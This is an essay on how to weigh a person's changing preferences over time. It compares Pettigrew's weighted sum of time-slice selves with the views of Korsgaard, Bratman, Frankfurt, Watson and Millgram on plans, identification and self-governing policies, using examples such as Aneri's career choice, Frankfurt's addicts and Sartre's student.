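# Plans or a vote among selves: whose decision counts when a person's preferences change

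## Counting a person's selves and asking what the person has decided

People's preferences change, sometimes over decades and sometimes within an evening. Someone who wanted a job with constant travel at twenty may want to sleep at home at forty. So it is not obvious which preferences a choice with long-term effects should satisfy. This is a problem for the person choosing, and also for anyone who helps them or chooses for them, such as a doctor, a trustee, a friend, or the makers of software that manages their time. A helper cannot simply do what the person wants if the person wants one thing now and another next year.

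Decision theorists, who study rational choice formally, ask how to combine the preferences that a person has at different times. Philosophers of action ask what makes a decision or a desire the person's own. Michael Bratman's planning theory of intention and Harry Frankfurt's account of identification (roughly, of which desires count as the person's own) each give part of an answer to this second question.

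*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Aneri, who has been offered a place on a police training programme and a job as a conservation officer with her local council. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. Conservation work mostly means following protocols written by committees, but it leaves some room for initiative, while police work leaves very little. Given her present values, conservation work would suit her and police work would frustrate her. But she knows that people tend to take on the values of their workplace. If she trains for the police, she will probably come to value conformity more and no longer feel frustrated. Police work would then fit her new values very slightly better than conservation work fits her present ones. Which offer should she accept?

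### The weighted sum

One way to answer is to treat Aneri as a committee of her time-slices. A time-slice, which Pettigrew calls a self, is a person at one moment or over a short period, with the preferences they hold then. A tally of selves is any rule that decides for a person by counting or averaging the preferences of their time-slices.

The simplest tally would be a majority vote, but majority voting can run in circles, and it takes no account of how much a voter cares. Pettigrew has a further complaint against adding up rankings. Two selves can rank the options alike while disagreeing about the facts and also about what matters, so that their agreement is only superficial. He therefore goes beneath the rankings to what produces them: credences, which are degrees of belief, and utilities, which are numbers for how much a self values an outcome. His rule is to choose the option *a* with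 the highest value of

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)]

Here *s* ranges over the ways things might turn out, including what Aneri's own values might be. For each outcome, we multiply the utility that each past, present and future self would assign to it by that self's weight α, and add up the results. The weights lie between 0 and 1, sum to 1, and may differ between outcomes. We then multiply each outcome's weighted total by the probability of that outcome if Aneri chooses *a*, and add up these products over all the outcomes.

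The probabilities are those of the present self alone. Pettigrew reasons that all the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none has a complaint if the present self uses its best current estimate. They share no such aim for their values, and a self would have a complaint if its utilities were not counted.

For Aneri's choice Pettigrew leaves the uncertainty out and supplies some numbers.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
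|---|---|---|---|
| Police work | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation work | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The future self in each row is the one who would exist if Aneri took that job. If she gives her past self a weight of 0.2, her present self 0.6 and her future self 0.2, police work scores 0.4 + 1.2 + 3.6 = 5.2. Conservation scores 6, as it does with any weights that sum to 1, so she should take the conservation job. If 0.2 of the weight moves from her present self to her future self, police work scores 0.4 + 0.8 + 7.2 = 8.4 and beats conservation. The jobs and what Aneri values at each time are the same in both calculations. Police work wins exactly when the future self's weight exceeds (n − m)/(k − m), where *m* is the low value of police work to her past and present selves, *k* is its high value to her future self, and *n* is the steady value of conservation. With these figures, that threshold is 4/16, or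 a quarter.

The result depends heavily on the 18. In the story as Pettigrew first tells it, police work would suit the later Aneri only very slightly better than conservation suits her now. With 7 in place of 18, the future self needs more than four-fifths of the total weight to carry the decision. But Pettigrew remarks that people mostly choose careers early, when most of their selves are still to come. If Aneri has one past self, one present self and ten future ones, all with equal weight, the future selves hold ten-twelfths of the total, and police work wins even with the 7. So the result can depend a good deal on how finely one divides a life, and a life has no ready-made divisions. The figures for all the selves must also be on a single scale, and philosophers dispute whether such comparisons make sense even within one person.

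Pettigrew concedes that his own rule has a stranger kind of sensitivity, which the philosopher Matthias Hild discovered in averages of this type. The verdict can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose Maura and Noni are thinking of going to a film called *Washington*, which may be a life of the president or a modern political drama. Maura is 75 per cent confident that it is the life, which she would rate at 3; she would rate the drama at −5. Noni's confidence and ratings are the other way round. Each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from the outing, and staying at home is worth 0 to both, so if one averages their ratings of "seeing the film", they should go. But if one averages their ratings of each possible film separately, both films come out at (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and they should stay at home. Pettigrew argues that this problem can be answered.

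The weighted sum still improves in one respect on the way people ordinarily think about such choices. Pettigrew thinks Aneri would be reasoning badly if she joined the police because she expected to be glad she did. That reasoning relies on how the future police officer would compare her own job with the one she turned down. He thinks Aneri should instead compare how much the police officer would value police work with how much the conservation officer would value conservation, and count her present view as well. In his example, a cafeteria offers two menus. One starts with a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then serves the sorbet. The other starts with a pill that makes the diner hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and then serves the ice cream. After either pill the diner would prefer the ice cream, yet it seems obvious that one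 should take the menu with the sorbet.

Pettigrew argues that Aneri should care now about what her later self would value as a police officer, because a person is like a corporate body. The University of Bristol existed in 1925 and exists today with different members, and its officers decide for all of them. Similarly, the present self is the chief executive of a series of selves until a successor takes over. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate, he describes the resulting obligation as something like a moral duty. He argues that future selves have a claim to be heard because present decisions affect them, and that past selves can have one too if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. He does not claim that the picture is new, and finds versions of it in Hume and, on some readings, in the Buddhist denial of an unchanging self.

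The duty does not fix the weights. Pettigrew finds hardly any rational constraints on them, and he says the few constraints he accepts are more moral in character. He does not require equal weights, since they could alienate a person from his or her own decisions. As a guide he borrows Derek Parfit's idea that what matters between a person's present and later selves is how far their mental lives overlap. Selves that share more memories, beliefs and values with the present self may reasonably count for more. For Aneri this is a reason against joining the police, because the officer she would become has values fairly different from her present ones. It also means that her present values affect the sum twice, once through their own weight and again in setting the weights of her other selves.

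Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, admires the book but doubts that it can guide an actual choice. She takes up Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that when he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks that Fernando should bind himself, because values count for more the closer they are to his present ones. Burri then introduces Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to the portraits. One may well think instead that Fernanda's later values are morally better and deserve more weight, and Pettigrew's theory can accommodate that too. But a theory that allows either weighting does not settle what Fernanda should do. Burri adds that she doubts any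 decision theory could do much better. Strohmaier (2021), in a review also called *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that readers may want more than the three pages Pettigrew spends rejecting the proposal that a person's higher-order utilities, that is, what the person values valuing, should settle the matter.

Burri's objection is more serious for a helper than for Aneri. Pettigrew's rule is advice to the person who is choosing, and that person can supply the weights. A friend or software applying the rule from outside would either use its own weights, and so in effect make the decision, or have to ask Aneri for hers, which is asking her for a decision of sorts before starting to count. Pettigrew later observed, in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), that philosophers had hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy.

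### A nation and a state

The committee picture also assumes that there are members to count, each with its own interests, before anything unites them. Christine Korsgaard disputes this in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, a reply to Parfit, who had argued that there is no deep sense in which a person is identical with whoever will occupy the same body later. She grants Parfit's claim for the sake of argument, but says that the reasons for regarding oneself as a single agent are practical and would remain even if it were true.

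She first asks what makes someone one person at a single moment, since a person is a bundle of wants, moods and projects. Part of her answer is that the bundle has only one body to act with. She cites patients in whom surgeons have cut the nerves that join the two halves of the brain. In one such patient the two hands worked against each other: one reached for his wife to hug her, and the other shoved her off. If the two halves never resolved such conflicts, neither would get anything done. The rest of her answer concerns what deliberating is like. People who deliberate stand back from their desires and choose among them for reasons, rather than waiting to see which is strongest. In doing so, they identify with some principle or way of choosing.

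Korsgaard then extends the argument over time. Most of what people care about takes time, careers and friendships above all, so even if a succession of different agents occupied one body, each would need the others' cooperation to have any kind of life. This picture resembles Pettigrew's corporation, but Korsgaard calls it misleading. Asking why the present self should cooperate with later ones assumes that it already has reasons of its own, complete without them. But to choose at all, it has to identify with something, such as being the person who is carrying out a certain plan of life, and such things extend into the future. Even a trivial action takes the agent some way forward in time. Aneri, weighing two careers, has hardly any reasons that concern this afternoon. Korsgaard concludes that, once one thinks of a person as an agent, the notion of a "merely present self" has no clear content.

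I suspect some readers will say that this argument proves less against the tally than one might hope, because Pettigrew's utilities already range over whole possible worlds. What Aneri values today can include what she will be doing in ten years, and the sum can count that. The argument is stronger against the motive for summing. Pettigrew presents the selves as parties with claims on one another, rather like colleagues or fellow citizens. If the present Aneri cannot even form a reason without assuming that she is the one who will carry it out, she and her later self are not related as separate parties.

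Korsgaard also distinguishes kinds of connection between a person's earlier and later states, which a tally by itself does not do. Some beliefs and desires persist only because nobody has examined them since childhood. Others persist because the person arrived at them or endorsed them, and Korsgaard calls these connections authorial. A person can change drastically and remain the same person in the sense that matters, so long as the change is her own doing. A surgeon who rewired her character overnight would break the connection. Aneri's case falls somewhere between the two, because she would choose the police knowing what it does to people, but the change would come from years of pressure by colleagues. Korsgaard admits that the line between changing oneself and being changed is hard to draw, and it seems very hard to draw in Aneri's case.

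Parfit had likened a person to a nation, which exists but is no more than its citizens living together in certain ways on a territory. Korsgaard thinks a state is the better model, and this comparison is her most useful contribution to the present question. She takes a nation to be a population with a shared history. A population becomes a state when it adopts a way of resolving conflicts, making decisions and planning for its future, and gives certain decisions by certain people or bodies the authority to count as its own. This doesn't create an extra entity, but when a survey of the citizens conflicts with an act of the legislature, the act is the state's decision.

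The comparison does not rule out counting. A population may write majority voting into its constitution, and a person might, I suppose, resolve to settle career questions by Pettigrew's formula. The count would then have authority because the citizens, or the person, adopted it as their way of deciding. Korsgaard's later *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999) applies the same thought to action in general: an action belongs to a person when it comes from the person's constitution as a whole, and not from some force at work inside. Millgram objects to the ideal of unity behind this view, arguing that philosophers have made unity look compulsory by contrasting it only with fragmentation, and holds that human agency is segmented.

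### Intentions, plans and their norms

Korsgaard's comparison leaves open what plays the role of legislation in a person's psychology. Bratman's candidate is ordinary planning, which is much more modest than a constitution.

Bratman starts from the idea that an intention is a different kind of attitude from a desire. Aneri can rationally want both the police job and the conservation job, even if she can't have both. But she cannot rationally intend to take both if she believes that she can hold only one. Her desires are things she weighs in deciding what to do, whereas an intention is a decision she has already made. It settles the question until she reopens it, which Bratman calls reconsideration. An intention also normally leads her to act when the time comes, while a desire is only one influence on what she does.

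Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, notes that people sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. The tally can miss such a decision. Suppose the weighted sum gives Aneri's two jobs the same score, and she picks conservation and writes to accept. A moment later her values may be unchanged and the sum still tied, but she has made a decision that a friend who wanted to help her would need to know about. One could try to add the decision to the sum as a new preference, or as the drawback of going back on her word. Those may well exist, but she could have decided privately, with no such drawback and without liking conservation any better than before.

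Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as elements of plans, which are typically partial. When Aneri decides on the conservation job, she does not yet know where she will live, how she will get to work, or what she will do about the evening class that clashes with it. She will fill in these details as the dates approach, but her partial plan already shapes her thinking in two ways.

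Her decision means she has to work out how to carry it out. She has to find a flat near the reserve only because she has decided to start in September. The decision also rules out options that conflict with it. A cheap lease two hundred miles away may be attractive in itself, but she need not weigh it against the others.

Plans are partial, and worth having, because nobody has the time or brainpower to work everything out on the spot. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), who were interested in designing artificial agents, made this point about both humans and robots. Any agent with limited resources needs some way to avoid recomputing the best option at every moment, and settling some questions in advance is one way to do that.

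A plan can do this only if its owner keeps it in some sort of order. Bratman's *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* lists the norms involved. Consistency requires that a person's plans can all succeed together, given what the person believes about the world. Agglomeration, a closely related norm, concerns plans that a person holds separately. If Aneri intends to be at the reserve on Saturday and also intends to visit her mother on Saturday, there is rational pressure on her to combine the two intentions, and to drop one if they conflict. Means-end coherence requires her to settle on the means to what she intends in time to use them. If she intends to start in September and believes that she needs a driving licence by then, but never forms an intention to take the test, she is incoherent even though no two of her plans conflict.

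Stability, the norm that bears most directly on changing preferences, applies to a person's plans across time, whereas consistency, agglomeration and means-end coherence apply at any one time. Stability allows a change of mind, but a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it as requiring a special reason to give up a plan once adopted. A slightly better offer, or reconsidering the old options on a bad day, would ordinarily not be enough.

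Sceptics such as Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny ask why anybody should obey these norms. If Aneri's reasons still favour conservation in June, she should take it for those reasons, and her earlier decision adds nothing. If her reasons no longer favour it, they ask why having once decided should hold her back. To them, insisting on coherence for its own sake looks like a taste for mental tidiness. Bratman replies that creatures with limited time do better overall if they are disposed to plan and to stick to their plans. He concedes that this is not enough, because a disposition can be beneficial in general and still give a bad result in a particular case, which is what the sceptic is asking about. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) therefore adds that the norms track conditions of governing oneself, both at a time and over time. Someone whose intentions conflict, or disappear each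 time the question comes up, has no clear standpoint from which to direct his or her own life. On this basis he defends what he calls a modest plan conservatism. The reply depends on the person's caring about self-governance over time, which Bratman describes as deeply entrenched in people like us but contingent, so a sceptic can still ask why someone without that concern should obey the norms.

These approaches lead a helper to ask different questions. Suppose that Aneri accepted the conservation post in March and signed a lease near the reserve. In June, after a dull week, she asks a friend whether she should take the police job, which is still open. The friend might ask what Aneri's selves prefer on balance. The friend would then have to guess how much her possible future self, a police officer, would value her work, and decide how much weight to give that self. The March acceptance need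 not matter, except for the trouble of undoing it. Or the friend might ask what Aneri has settled, and would first need to find out whether she is reopening the question or only complaining about her week. If she had never accepted either offer, the answer would be that she has settled nothing yet, which her friend could not have learned from a weighted sum.

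## Frankfurt's addicts: which desires speak for the person

Aneri's friend can ask her what she has decided and take the answer as hers. With an addict this is harder. A man who has given up a drug may ask his friend not to give him any, then ask for it an hour later, sincerely and urgently. If the friend treats the first request as a decision and the second as a craving, the friend is assuming that some of the man's wants represent him better than others, though he has all of them. Philosophers say that the wants that represent a person better "speak for" him.

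Explanations of the difference usually start with Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Gary Watson reprinted it in his anthology *Free Will* (1982), next to his own 1975 reply, *Free Agency*.

### Three addicts

Most desires are desires to do something, such as to eat or to go for a walk. Frankfurt calls these first-order desires. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. In Frankfurt's example, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better. He doesn't want to take the drug, and he may even make sure that he can't. Someone who wants a particular desire to move him to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. The doctor has no such volition about his craving, but a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to win out over his other desires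 does have one.

Frankfurt then imagines three men with the same physical addiction, which none of them can resist. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to overcome it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to win. By forming this volition, he "identifies" with that desire, which for Frankfurt means making it more truly his own. This is why he can say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his, a claim that sounds odd but makes sense.

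The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade, he would try to revive it. The wanton has no second-order volitions. He may want the drug and also want to refrain, and he may reason cleverly about how to get it, but he does not care which desire moves him. Frankfurt counts all nonhuman animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks adults sometimes act wantonly.

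Suppose the unwilling addict is awake for sixteen hours, and the craving is his strongest desire for ten of them. If each hour counts as a vote for whichever desire is strongest, the drug wins ten to six. A content feed that goes by clicks alone in effect counts votes this way. A wanton's day could split the same way, and the count would leave nothing out, because he has no preference about which desire wins. But the unwilling addict wants the craving to lose during all sixteen hours, including the ten when it is strongest, so counting those ten as votes for the drug misrepresents what he thinks.

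A defender of the tally may reply that this version is too crude, because Pettigrew's utilities can include what a person wants his own desires to be. If, in a bad hour, the craving counts for 9, the wish to refrain counts for 4, and the volition adds 3 to the side of refraining, the drug still wins by 9 to 7. If the volition adds 6, the drug loses. The result therefore depends on how strongly the addict feels about his craving. But his complaint is that the craving should not be moving him at all, and he could make that complaint without much feeling. Giving the craving a weight of zero would produce the right answer, but we can't know that zero is the right weight unless we already know which desire he sides with.

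Frankfurt used the addicts to explain free will. He argued that the unwilling addict's will is not free because it is not the will the addict wants. The willing addict's will is not free either, since the craving would move him whatever he thought of it, but he takes the drug freely because he has the will he wants. Garnett (2017), in *Agency and Inner Freedom*, doubts that being alienated from a desire can explain a loss of freedom. He considers Jane, an alcoholic who desperately wants to stop. If "Jane" means the woman with all her motives, her urge to drink is one of them, and it no more prevents her from staying sober than the wish to finish a good book prevents a reader from leaving the room. If "Jane" means only the part of her that wants to be sober, the urge does constrain her, but as something outside her rather than as her own desire. Someone still has to decide whether to pour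 Jane a drink, and even if Frankfurt has not explained what is wrong with her freedom, he may have explained why her request for one is poor evidence of what she wants.

### One more desire

Watson objects that second-order volitions are only desires. The wanton does not care which of his first-order desires wins, and a person could be just as indifferent about his second-order desires. Suppose the addict's wish to be rid of his craving is left over from a strict upbringing, and he finds it as tiresome as the craving. It is then hard to see why the wish should speak for him merely because it is a desire about a desire. In Watson's view, adding such desires to an inner conflict only increases the number of competing desires. A third-order desire in favour of the wish would raise the same doubt.

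Frankfurt anticipated the regress and replied to it in his 1971 paper. When someone identifies decisively with a desire, he argued, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If a man wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, no question remains about whether he wants to want this. Watson objects that if a decisive commitment is just a refusal to go up another level, it is arbitrary, and if the commitment is what gives a desire its standing, the desire's order doesn't matter. He adds that people mostly commit themselves to courses of action rather than to desires. An addict asks himself whether to stop, and if he decides to stop, he will naturally also want the craving not to move him.

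Watson himself proposes that a person's values determine which desires represent her. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath without seeing anything good about doing so. Her values are the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and honest, make for a good life. They make up her standpoint. She can reject some of them on the basis of others, but she cannot step back from all of them at once, because she would have nothing left to judge from.

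Watson also notices that a strong desire can temporarily change a person's judgement. During a craving, the drug seems worth taking to an addict who thought otherwise an hour before and will think otherwise an hour later. Watson admits that this makes it harder to say what a person's values are. It is also a reason for a helper not to ask about them at the height of the craving.

Holton (2009) explains in *Identification*, a set of lecture notes, that by identifying with a desire Frankfurt means something closer to accepting it. Frankfurt rejected the view that identification depends on values, so a person can identify with a desire he thinks trivial or does not approve of. This seems right about much of ordinary life. Someone may regard his love of gambling for pennies as entirely his own without thinking that it belongs in a good life.

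### Decisions and satisfaction

Frankfurt later developed the idea of commitment in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), comparing it to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures several times could always add it up again, but at some point he decides to stop because he expects the same answer. According to Frankfurt, a person can likewise stop questioning his desires without being arbitrary, provided he finds no disturbing conflict among them.

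Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt's concept of identification*, explains which conflicts between desires require a person to take a side, in Frankfurt's view. A man who wants to see a film and to play football can do one after the other, but Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father, could not resolve his conflict that way. Frankfurt thinks that in such a case the person must decide for one side wholeheartedly, or without reservation. The rejected desire may continue to trouble him, but it is then external to him, as the craving is to the unwilling addict.

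Chen objects that a wholehearted decision can still be arbitrary. Someone might decide without reservation and be able to explain the decision only by saying that he felt like it. Frankfurt cannot rule this out, because he allows people to identify with a desire for no reason. Holton adds that deciding does not guarantee unity. A person could decide for one desire over a second, for the second over a third, and then for the third over the first.

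By *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt no longer thought that a person could end ambivalence by an act of will. He analysed wholeheartedness as satisfaction, which he described as "an absence of restlessness or resistance". A satisfied person has no inclination to change his attitudes. Because satisfaction is an absence, it does not need a further attitude to approve of it, which gives Frankfurt a way to stop the regress.

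But people who know their own minds are often restless. Scanlon, rereading 25 years of Frankfurt's papers, noticed that Frankfurt had first asked when a desire belongs to someone, as a condition of holding him responsible, and had later described an ideal of psychic health. The unwilling addict falls far short of that ideal, yet anyone who listened to him would know where he stands. If only untroubled people had a standpoint, the people who most need help doing what they have decided to do would not have one. Chen therefore distinguishes weak identification, in which someone endorses a desire while still in conflict about it, from strong, wholehearted identification, and argues that the weak kind is enough to make a desire the person's own.

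### Policies about what to count

Bratman keeps Frankfurt's idea that people take a stand on their own motives, but replaces second-order desires with policies. In planning theory, a policy is a general intention covering a recurring kind of situation, such as to wear a seat belt whenever one drives. A self-governing policy is about how much weight to give a consideration when deciding what to do. In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) sets out Bratman's account in detail before criticising it, and compares these policies to a hiring committee's decisions about how to decide. The committee might resolve to give a candidate's field a great deal of weight and to ignore rank.

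The unwilling addict could adopt a policy of not counting his craving as a reason to take the drug. When he considers how to spend the evening, he then does not weigh the enjoyment the drug would give him against his reasons for staying clean. He can still treat the craving as a reason to do other things, such as ringing his sister or avoiding a certain street when he feels it coming on.

A policy of this kind is a decision, so the norms of consistency, means-end coherence and stability apply to it but not to desires of any order.

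Policies can also settle what values leave open. Suppose two addicts agree that the drug is bad for them and that friendship is good, and both have old friends who still use. One decides to give no weight to the pleasure of those friends' company, and the other decides to give it some. Their shared values require neither policy, but each man has settled something about how he will live, and someone who wanted to help him would need to know what he had decided.

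Millgram includes among Bratman's conditions that the policy be effective, meaning that the person's deliberation and choices comply with it. This complicates the case of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes the drug every time. His policy can still control much of what he does before that, such as throwing away his supply or asking a friend to hold his money. If it affected nothing he did, one might reasonably wonder whether he had a policy at all or merely regretted taking the drug.

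Bratman uses an idea about personal identity that goes back to John Locke to explain why a policy speaks for the addict when a desire about his desires does not. On this view, psychological connections make someone the same person over the years. Locke thought of memory, and later philosophers added other connections, such as the one between forming an intention and carrying it out. Plans create many such connections, and self-governing policies create more because they affect which plans a person makes. The addict who adopted his policy in January turns down an invitation in March because of it, and sees himself as keeping to his decision. In May he chooses a flat on the same basis. Bratman infers that an attitude that helps make him one person over time in this way has the authority to speak for him.

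Adapting Frankfurt's idea of satisfaction, Bratman adds that the policy has this authority only if none of the person's other self-governing policies challenges it. A passing wish to be rid of the policy does not count as a challenge, and neither does feeling wretched. This version fits the unwilling addict much better than Frankfurt's does, because the addict can be in torment and still be satisfied in Bratman's sense. But if he were a musician with an equally settled policy of putting his playing first, and were convinced that he played well only on the drug, his policies would conflict and neither would speak for him. The next section discusses this predicament through the example of Sartre's student.

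### Whether continuity gives authority

Christopher Franklin objects that the craving passes the same test. It too persists from week to week, and it leads the addict to form plans that he later acts on. It therefore connects his earlier and later states in the way Bratman's Lockean account describes, yet he is alienated from it. Franklin concludes that an attitude can help unify a person's life over time without speaking for that person.

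Millgram similarly argues that something can help to hold a thing together without speaking for it. Covers hold a book together, but the words on a cover need not match the book's contents. Police forces help to hold states together, but a police announcement is not automatically an act of the state. He also imagines a man who spends his summer afternoons working out how he would give away a fortune. The man's policy is to favour any institution that will put his name to something ridiculous, and he dreams of endowing the Foolish Professorship of Philosophy. He has kept up the fantasy for years and none of his other policies conflict with it, but he knows it is a fantasy, and it doesn't speak for him.

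One can reply that these examples leave out what self-governing policies do. The craving connects the addict's weeks by repeatedly pushing him in the same direction, while his policy connects them by settling what he will treat as a reason, and he refers back to it when he deliberates. The man with the imaginary fortune has a policy that guides none of his actual decisions. Bratman's appeal to self-governance in *Rational Planning Agency* makes this kind of reply easier, because a craving does not become part of a person's standpoint merely by persisting.

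This reply seems enough to separate the policy from the craving, but it also implies that Franklin is partly right. If the policy gets its authority partly from its role in deliberation, that authority cannot come entirely from continuity over time. Continuity may still explain why a helper should give more weight to a policy the addict has lived by since January than to one he announced this morning.

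Franklin also argues that Bratman's account leaves out some decisions that are plainly a person's own. His example is Kevin, who is torn about how to spend his summer. In a moment of awakening, Kevin judges that it would be best to devote the summer to his family, and he decides to do so. The decision seems to be his even though he had not first settled on a policy he was satisfied with. It would not help Bratman to say that Kevin identifies with his desire by making the decision. Bratman wants this identification to explain what makes the decision Kevin's own, so it would have to come before the decision.

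This looks like a strong objection to a complete theory of self-directed action, but Bratman's aim is more modest. Millgram, who is no ally of his, points out that Bratman offers one model of self-government and does not claim it is the only one. A helper is also better placed than the theorist, since a friend who turns up the next day can ask Kevin what he has decided.

### Watson's question again

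Franklin asks whether other things hold a life together as well as policies do. Watson's question about desires also applies to policies. Suppose the addict has lived since boyhood by a policy of never treating his own distress as a reason to ask for help. It has shaped his friendships and his choice of work, so it has connected the parts of his life as much as anything has. Lately he has begun to feel that the policy is his father's, not his own. If he can be alienated from a policy, it seems to need his endorsement before it can speak for him, and the regress starts again. If it can speak for him without his endorsement, Bratman has to explain why the craving can't.

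Bratman can reply in two ways. First, he can say that the addict's policy about his craving may include giving weight to that policy itself, so it needs no further policy above it. This avoids the regress, but it can't give the policy its authority, since a foolish policy could include the same clause. Second, he can examine what the addict's alienation consists of. If the addict has decided to start treating his distress as a reason to ask for help, he has a new policy that challenges the old one, and on Bratman's account the old one no longer speaks for him unopposed. If he has only a passing sense of strangeness, Bratman can deny that it matters, just as a person may briefly feel distant from their own marriage without it mattering.

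The hard cases are in between, when someone has long been estranged from a policy but has not replaced it. In these cases, Bratman's account gives the old policy an authority that the person might well dispute. A helper who knew about the estrangement would do better to ask the addict whether he still means to live by the policy than to keep applying it for him.

### A life in segments

The addict with his father's policy at least has a policy that fits the rest of his life. Millgram doubts that people need to be this unified, or that they always do well when they are. He points out that the Romantics valued inner conflict because they thought a person without it would stop growing. His main argument is that people learn the standards of one role or setting, live by them for some years, and then move to another where those standards are useless. Such a life has segments, each with policies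 suited to it, and something other than a policy has to get the person from one segment to the next.

His example is a Jewish professor of philosophy in Germany in the 1930s. The professor's policies are to follow his old supervisor's advice, not to base important decisions on outlandish rumours, and to keep politics out of his career. Then he loses the right to hold an academic post. His supervisor tells him things are bound to get better, and the rumours are about what happens to Jews the authorities have "resettled". If he keeps following his policies, he will probably die.

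Bratman allows people to revise one policy on the basis of another, but Millgram stipulates that none of the professor's policies covers what is happening. The professor could not have adopted one in advance, because nobody could have foreseen these circumstances. If he abandons his policies and flees, he is clearly thinking for himself, yet Bratman's account does not explain how the decision can be his.

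The professor's concern for staying alive and protecting his family would not tell him when an outlandish rumour deserves belief, which is what he most needs to know. This is so even if he had these deeper concerns all along and gives up some rules about his career for their sake. It seems better to accept that Bratman has described one kind of self-government and that there are others. Millgram accepts that policies serve people well within a stable stretch of life.

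The objection also applies to less dramatic changes, such as an addict's first weeks without the drug. His new policy is a few days old. For years he has had other policies, about which friends to see and what makes a good evening, and most of his habits still follow them. Millgram thinks the distinction between what is merely mine and what is really mine is especially useful at such a time, because it lets a person catch himself doing things in the old way and think, "that's not my policy anymore". But the new policy conflicts with the old ones, so he does not seem to be satisfied with it in Bratman's sense, and it ought not to speak for him yet.

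Bratman could reply that once the addict has withdrawn his old policies, they are only habits, and habits don't count against a policy. This reply works if the addict has clearly withdrawn them. But he may withdraw them one at a time, as he notices them, and for some months it may be unclear how many he still has. A friend can help by asking about a particular case, such as whether he still wants to be included in Friday evenings.

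### Endorsement made by someone else

Frankfurt briefly considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately got addicted. He compares the case to a lamp with two switches, either of which can turn it on. If two people press the switches at the same moment, without knowing of each other, each is fully responsible for the light. Likewise, he says, the addict and the person who got him addicted may both be fully responsible for his taking the drug.

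But Frankfurt's answer about responsibility does not settle whether a helper should count the addict's endorsement of his life. In the introduction to his anthology, Watson points to the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions its members to like their lot. They may well have the desires they want to have, and act on them. Watson concludes that brainwashing and indoctrination need to be analyzed differently from compulsive desires, and he admits that his own account of values has the same gap. Bratman's account appears to have it too. Suppose that a dealer spends a year conditioning a man to adopt a policy of putting the drug before everything else. The policy guides the man's deliberation, connects one month of his life with the next, and conflicts with none of his other policies. It meets all of Bratman's conditions, because none of them concerns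 where a policy came from.

The obvious remedy, requiring people to adopt their policies for themselves, asks too much. As Millgram observes, children copy their policies from their parents, the television and one another. They can't begin by choosing among these policies, because they don't yet have settled policies to choose with. Hardly anyone would have a policy that spoke for them if copied policies never did.

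A narrower test would ask whether the man would keep his policy if he learned how he had acquired it. Many people would pass. If a woman learned that she was punctual only because her grandmother had been, she would probably stay punctual. But a thorough manipulator could also make the man indifferent to the discovery. Perhaps a better question is whether the process left him able to question the policy as he acquired it. This comes close to Korsgaard's distinction between changing oneself and being changed, and it is hard to apply for the same reason, since upbringing and advertising also discourage questions to some degree.

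The dealer cannot defend himself by saying that he only gives the man what he wants, because the dealer produced the endorsement he appeals to. It is harder to say what a doctor who meets the man later should do. She would put her own judgement in place of his by disregarding his policy, but following it would complete what the dealer began. She could try to get him away from the dealer for a while and ask him again, though he might give the same answer.

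## Sartre's student: choosing between two commitments

The unwilling addict sides with one of his desires against another. But some people endorse both sides of a conflict, and asking them which side is really theirs doesn't help them decide what to do. The best-known example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*. During the German occupation of France, one of Sartre's students came to him for advice. The student's elder brother had died in the fighting of 1940, and the student lived alone with his mother, who depended on him. He could stay and look after her, or try to reach England and join the Free French. Sartre told him he was free and would have to choose.

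Suppose the student has long had two self-governing policies: to give great weight in his decisions to his mother's needs, and to give great weight to the defence of his country. In peacetime he could live by both. Now they require incompatible actions, and he is in the same position as the musician who plays well only on the drug. He would reaffirm either policy if asked, so his endorsement does not settle the choice.

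In *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, Brunero explains that Frankfurt calls people ambivalent only if their higher-order attitudes conflict and they identify with both sides. The student is therefore ambivalent, but the unwilling addict isn't. Frankfurt thought ambivalence was as irrational as holding contradictory beliefs, because it keeps people from pursuing their goals effectively. Brunero disagrees. He imagines Sally, who could become an academic philosopher, which she would find fulfilling, or take a job in Silicon Valley and give far more to charity. She endorses both aims and cannot rank the two careers. Brunero grants that her mixed feelings may make her easier to distract, but she could still choose philosophy and succeed at it while regretting how little she can give away. The student, too, has to decide before he can act, but he doesn't have to resolve his feelings.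 He could stay and look after his mother well while often wishing he were fighting.

### Neither better nor equal

The student's difficulty goes beyond the two options being close in value. Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurate, or incomparable, if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. Slightly improving one option shows how this differs from a tie. If staying and leaving were equally good, a slightly safer route to England would make leaving the better choice. But the student could hear of a safer route and still be unable to rank the two.

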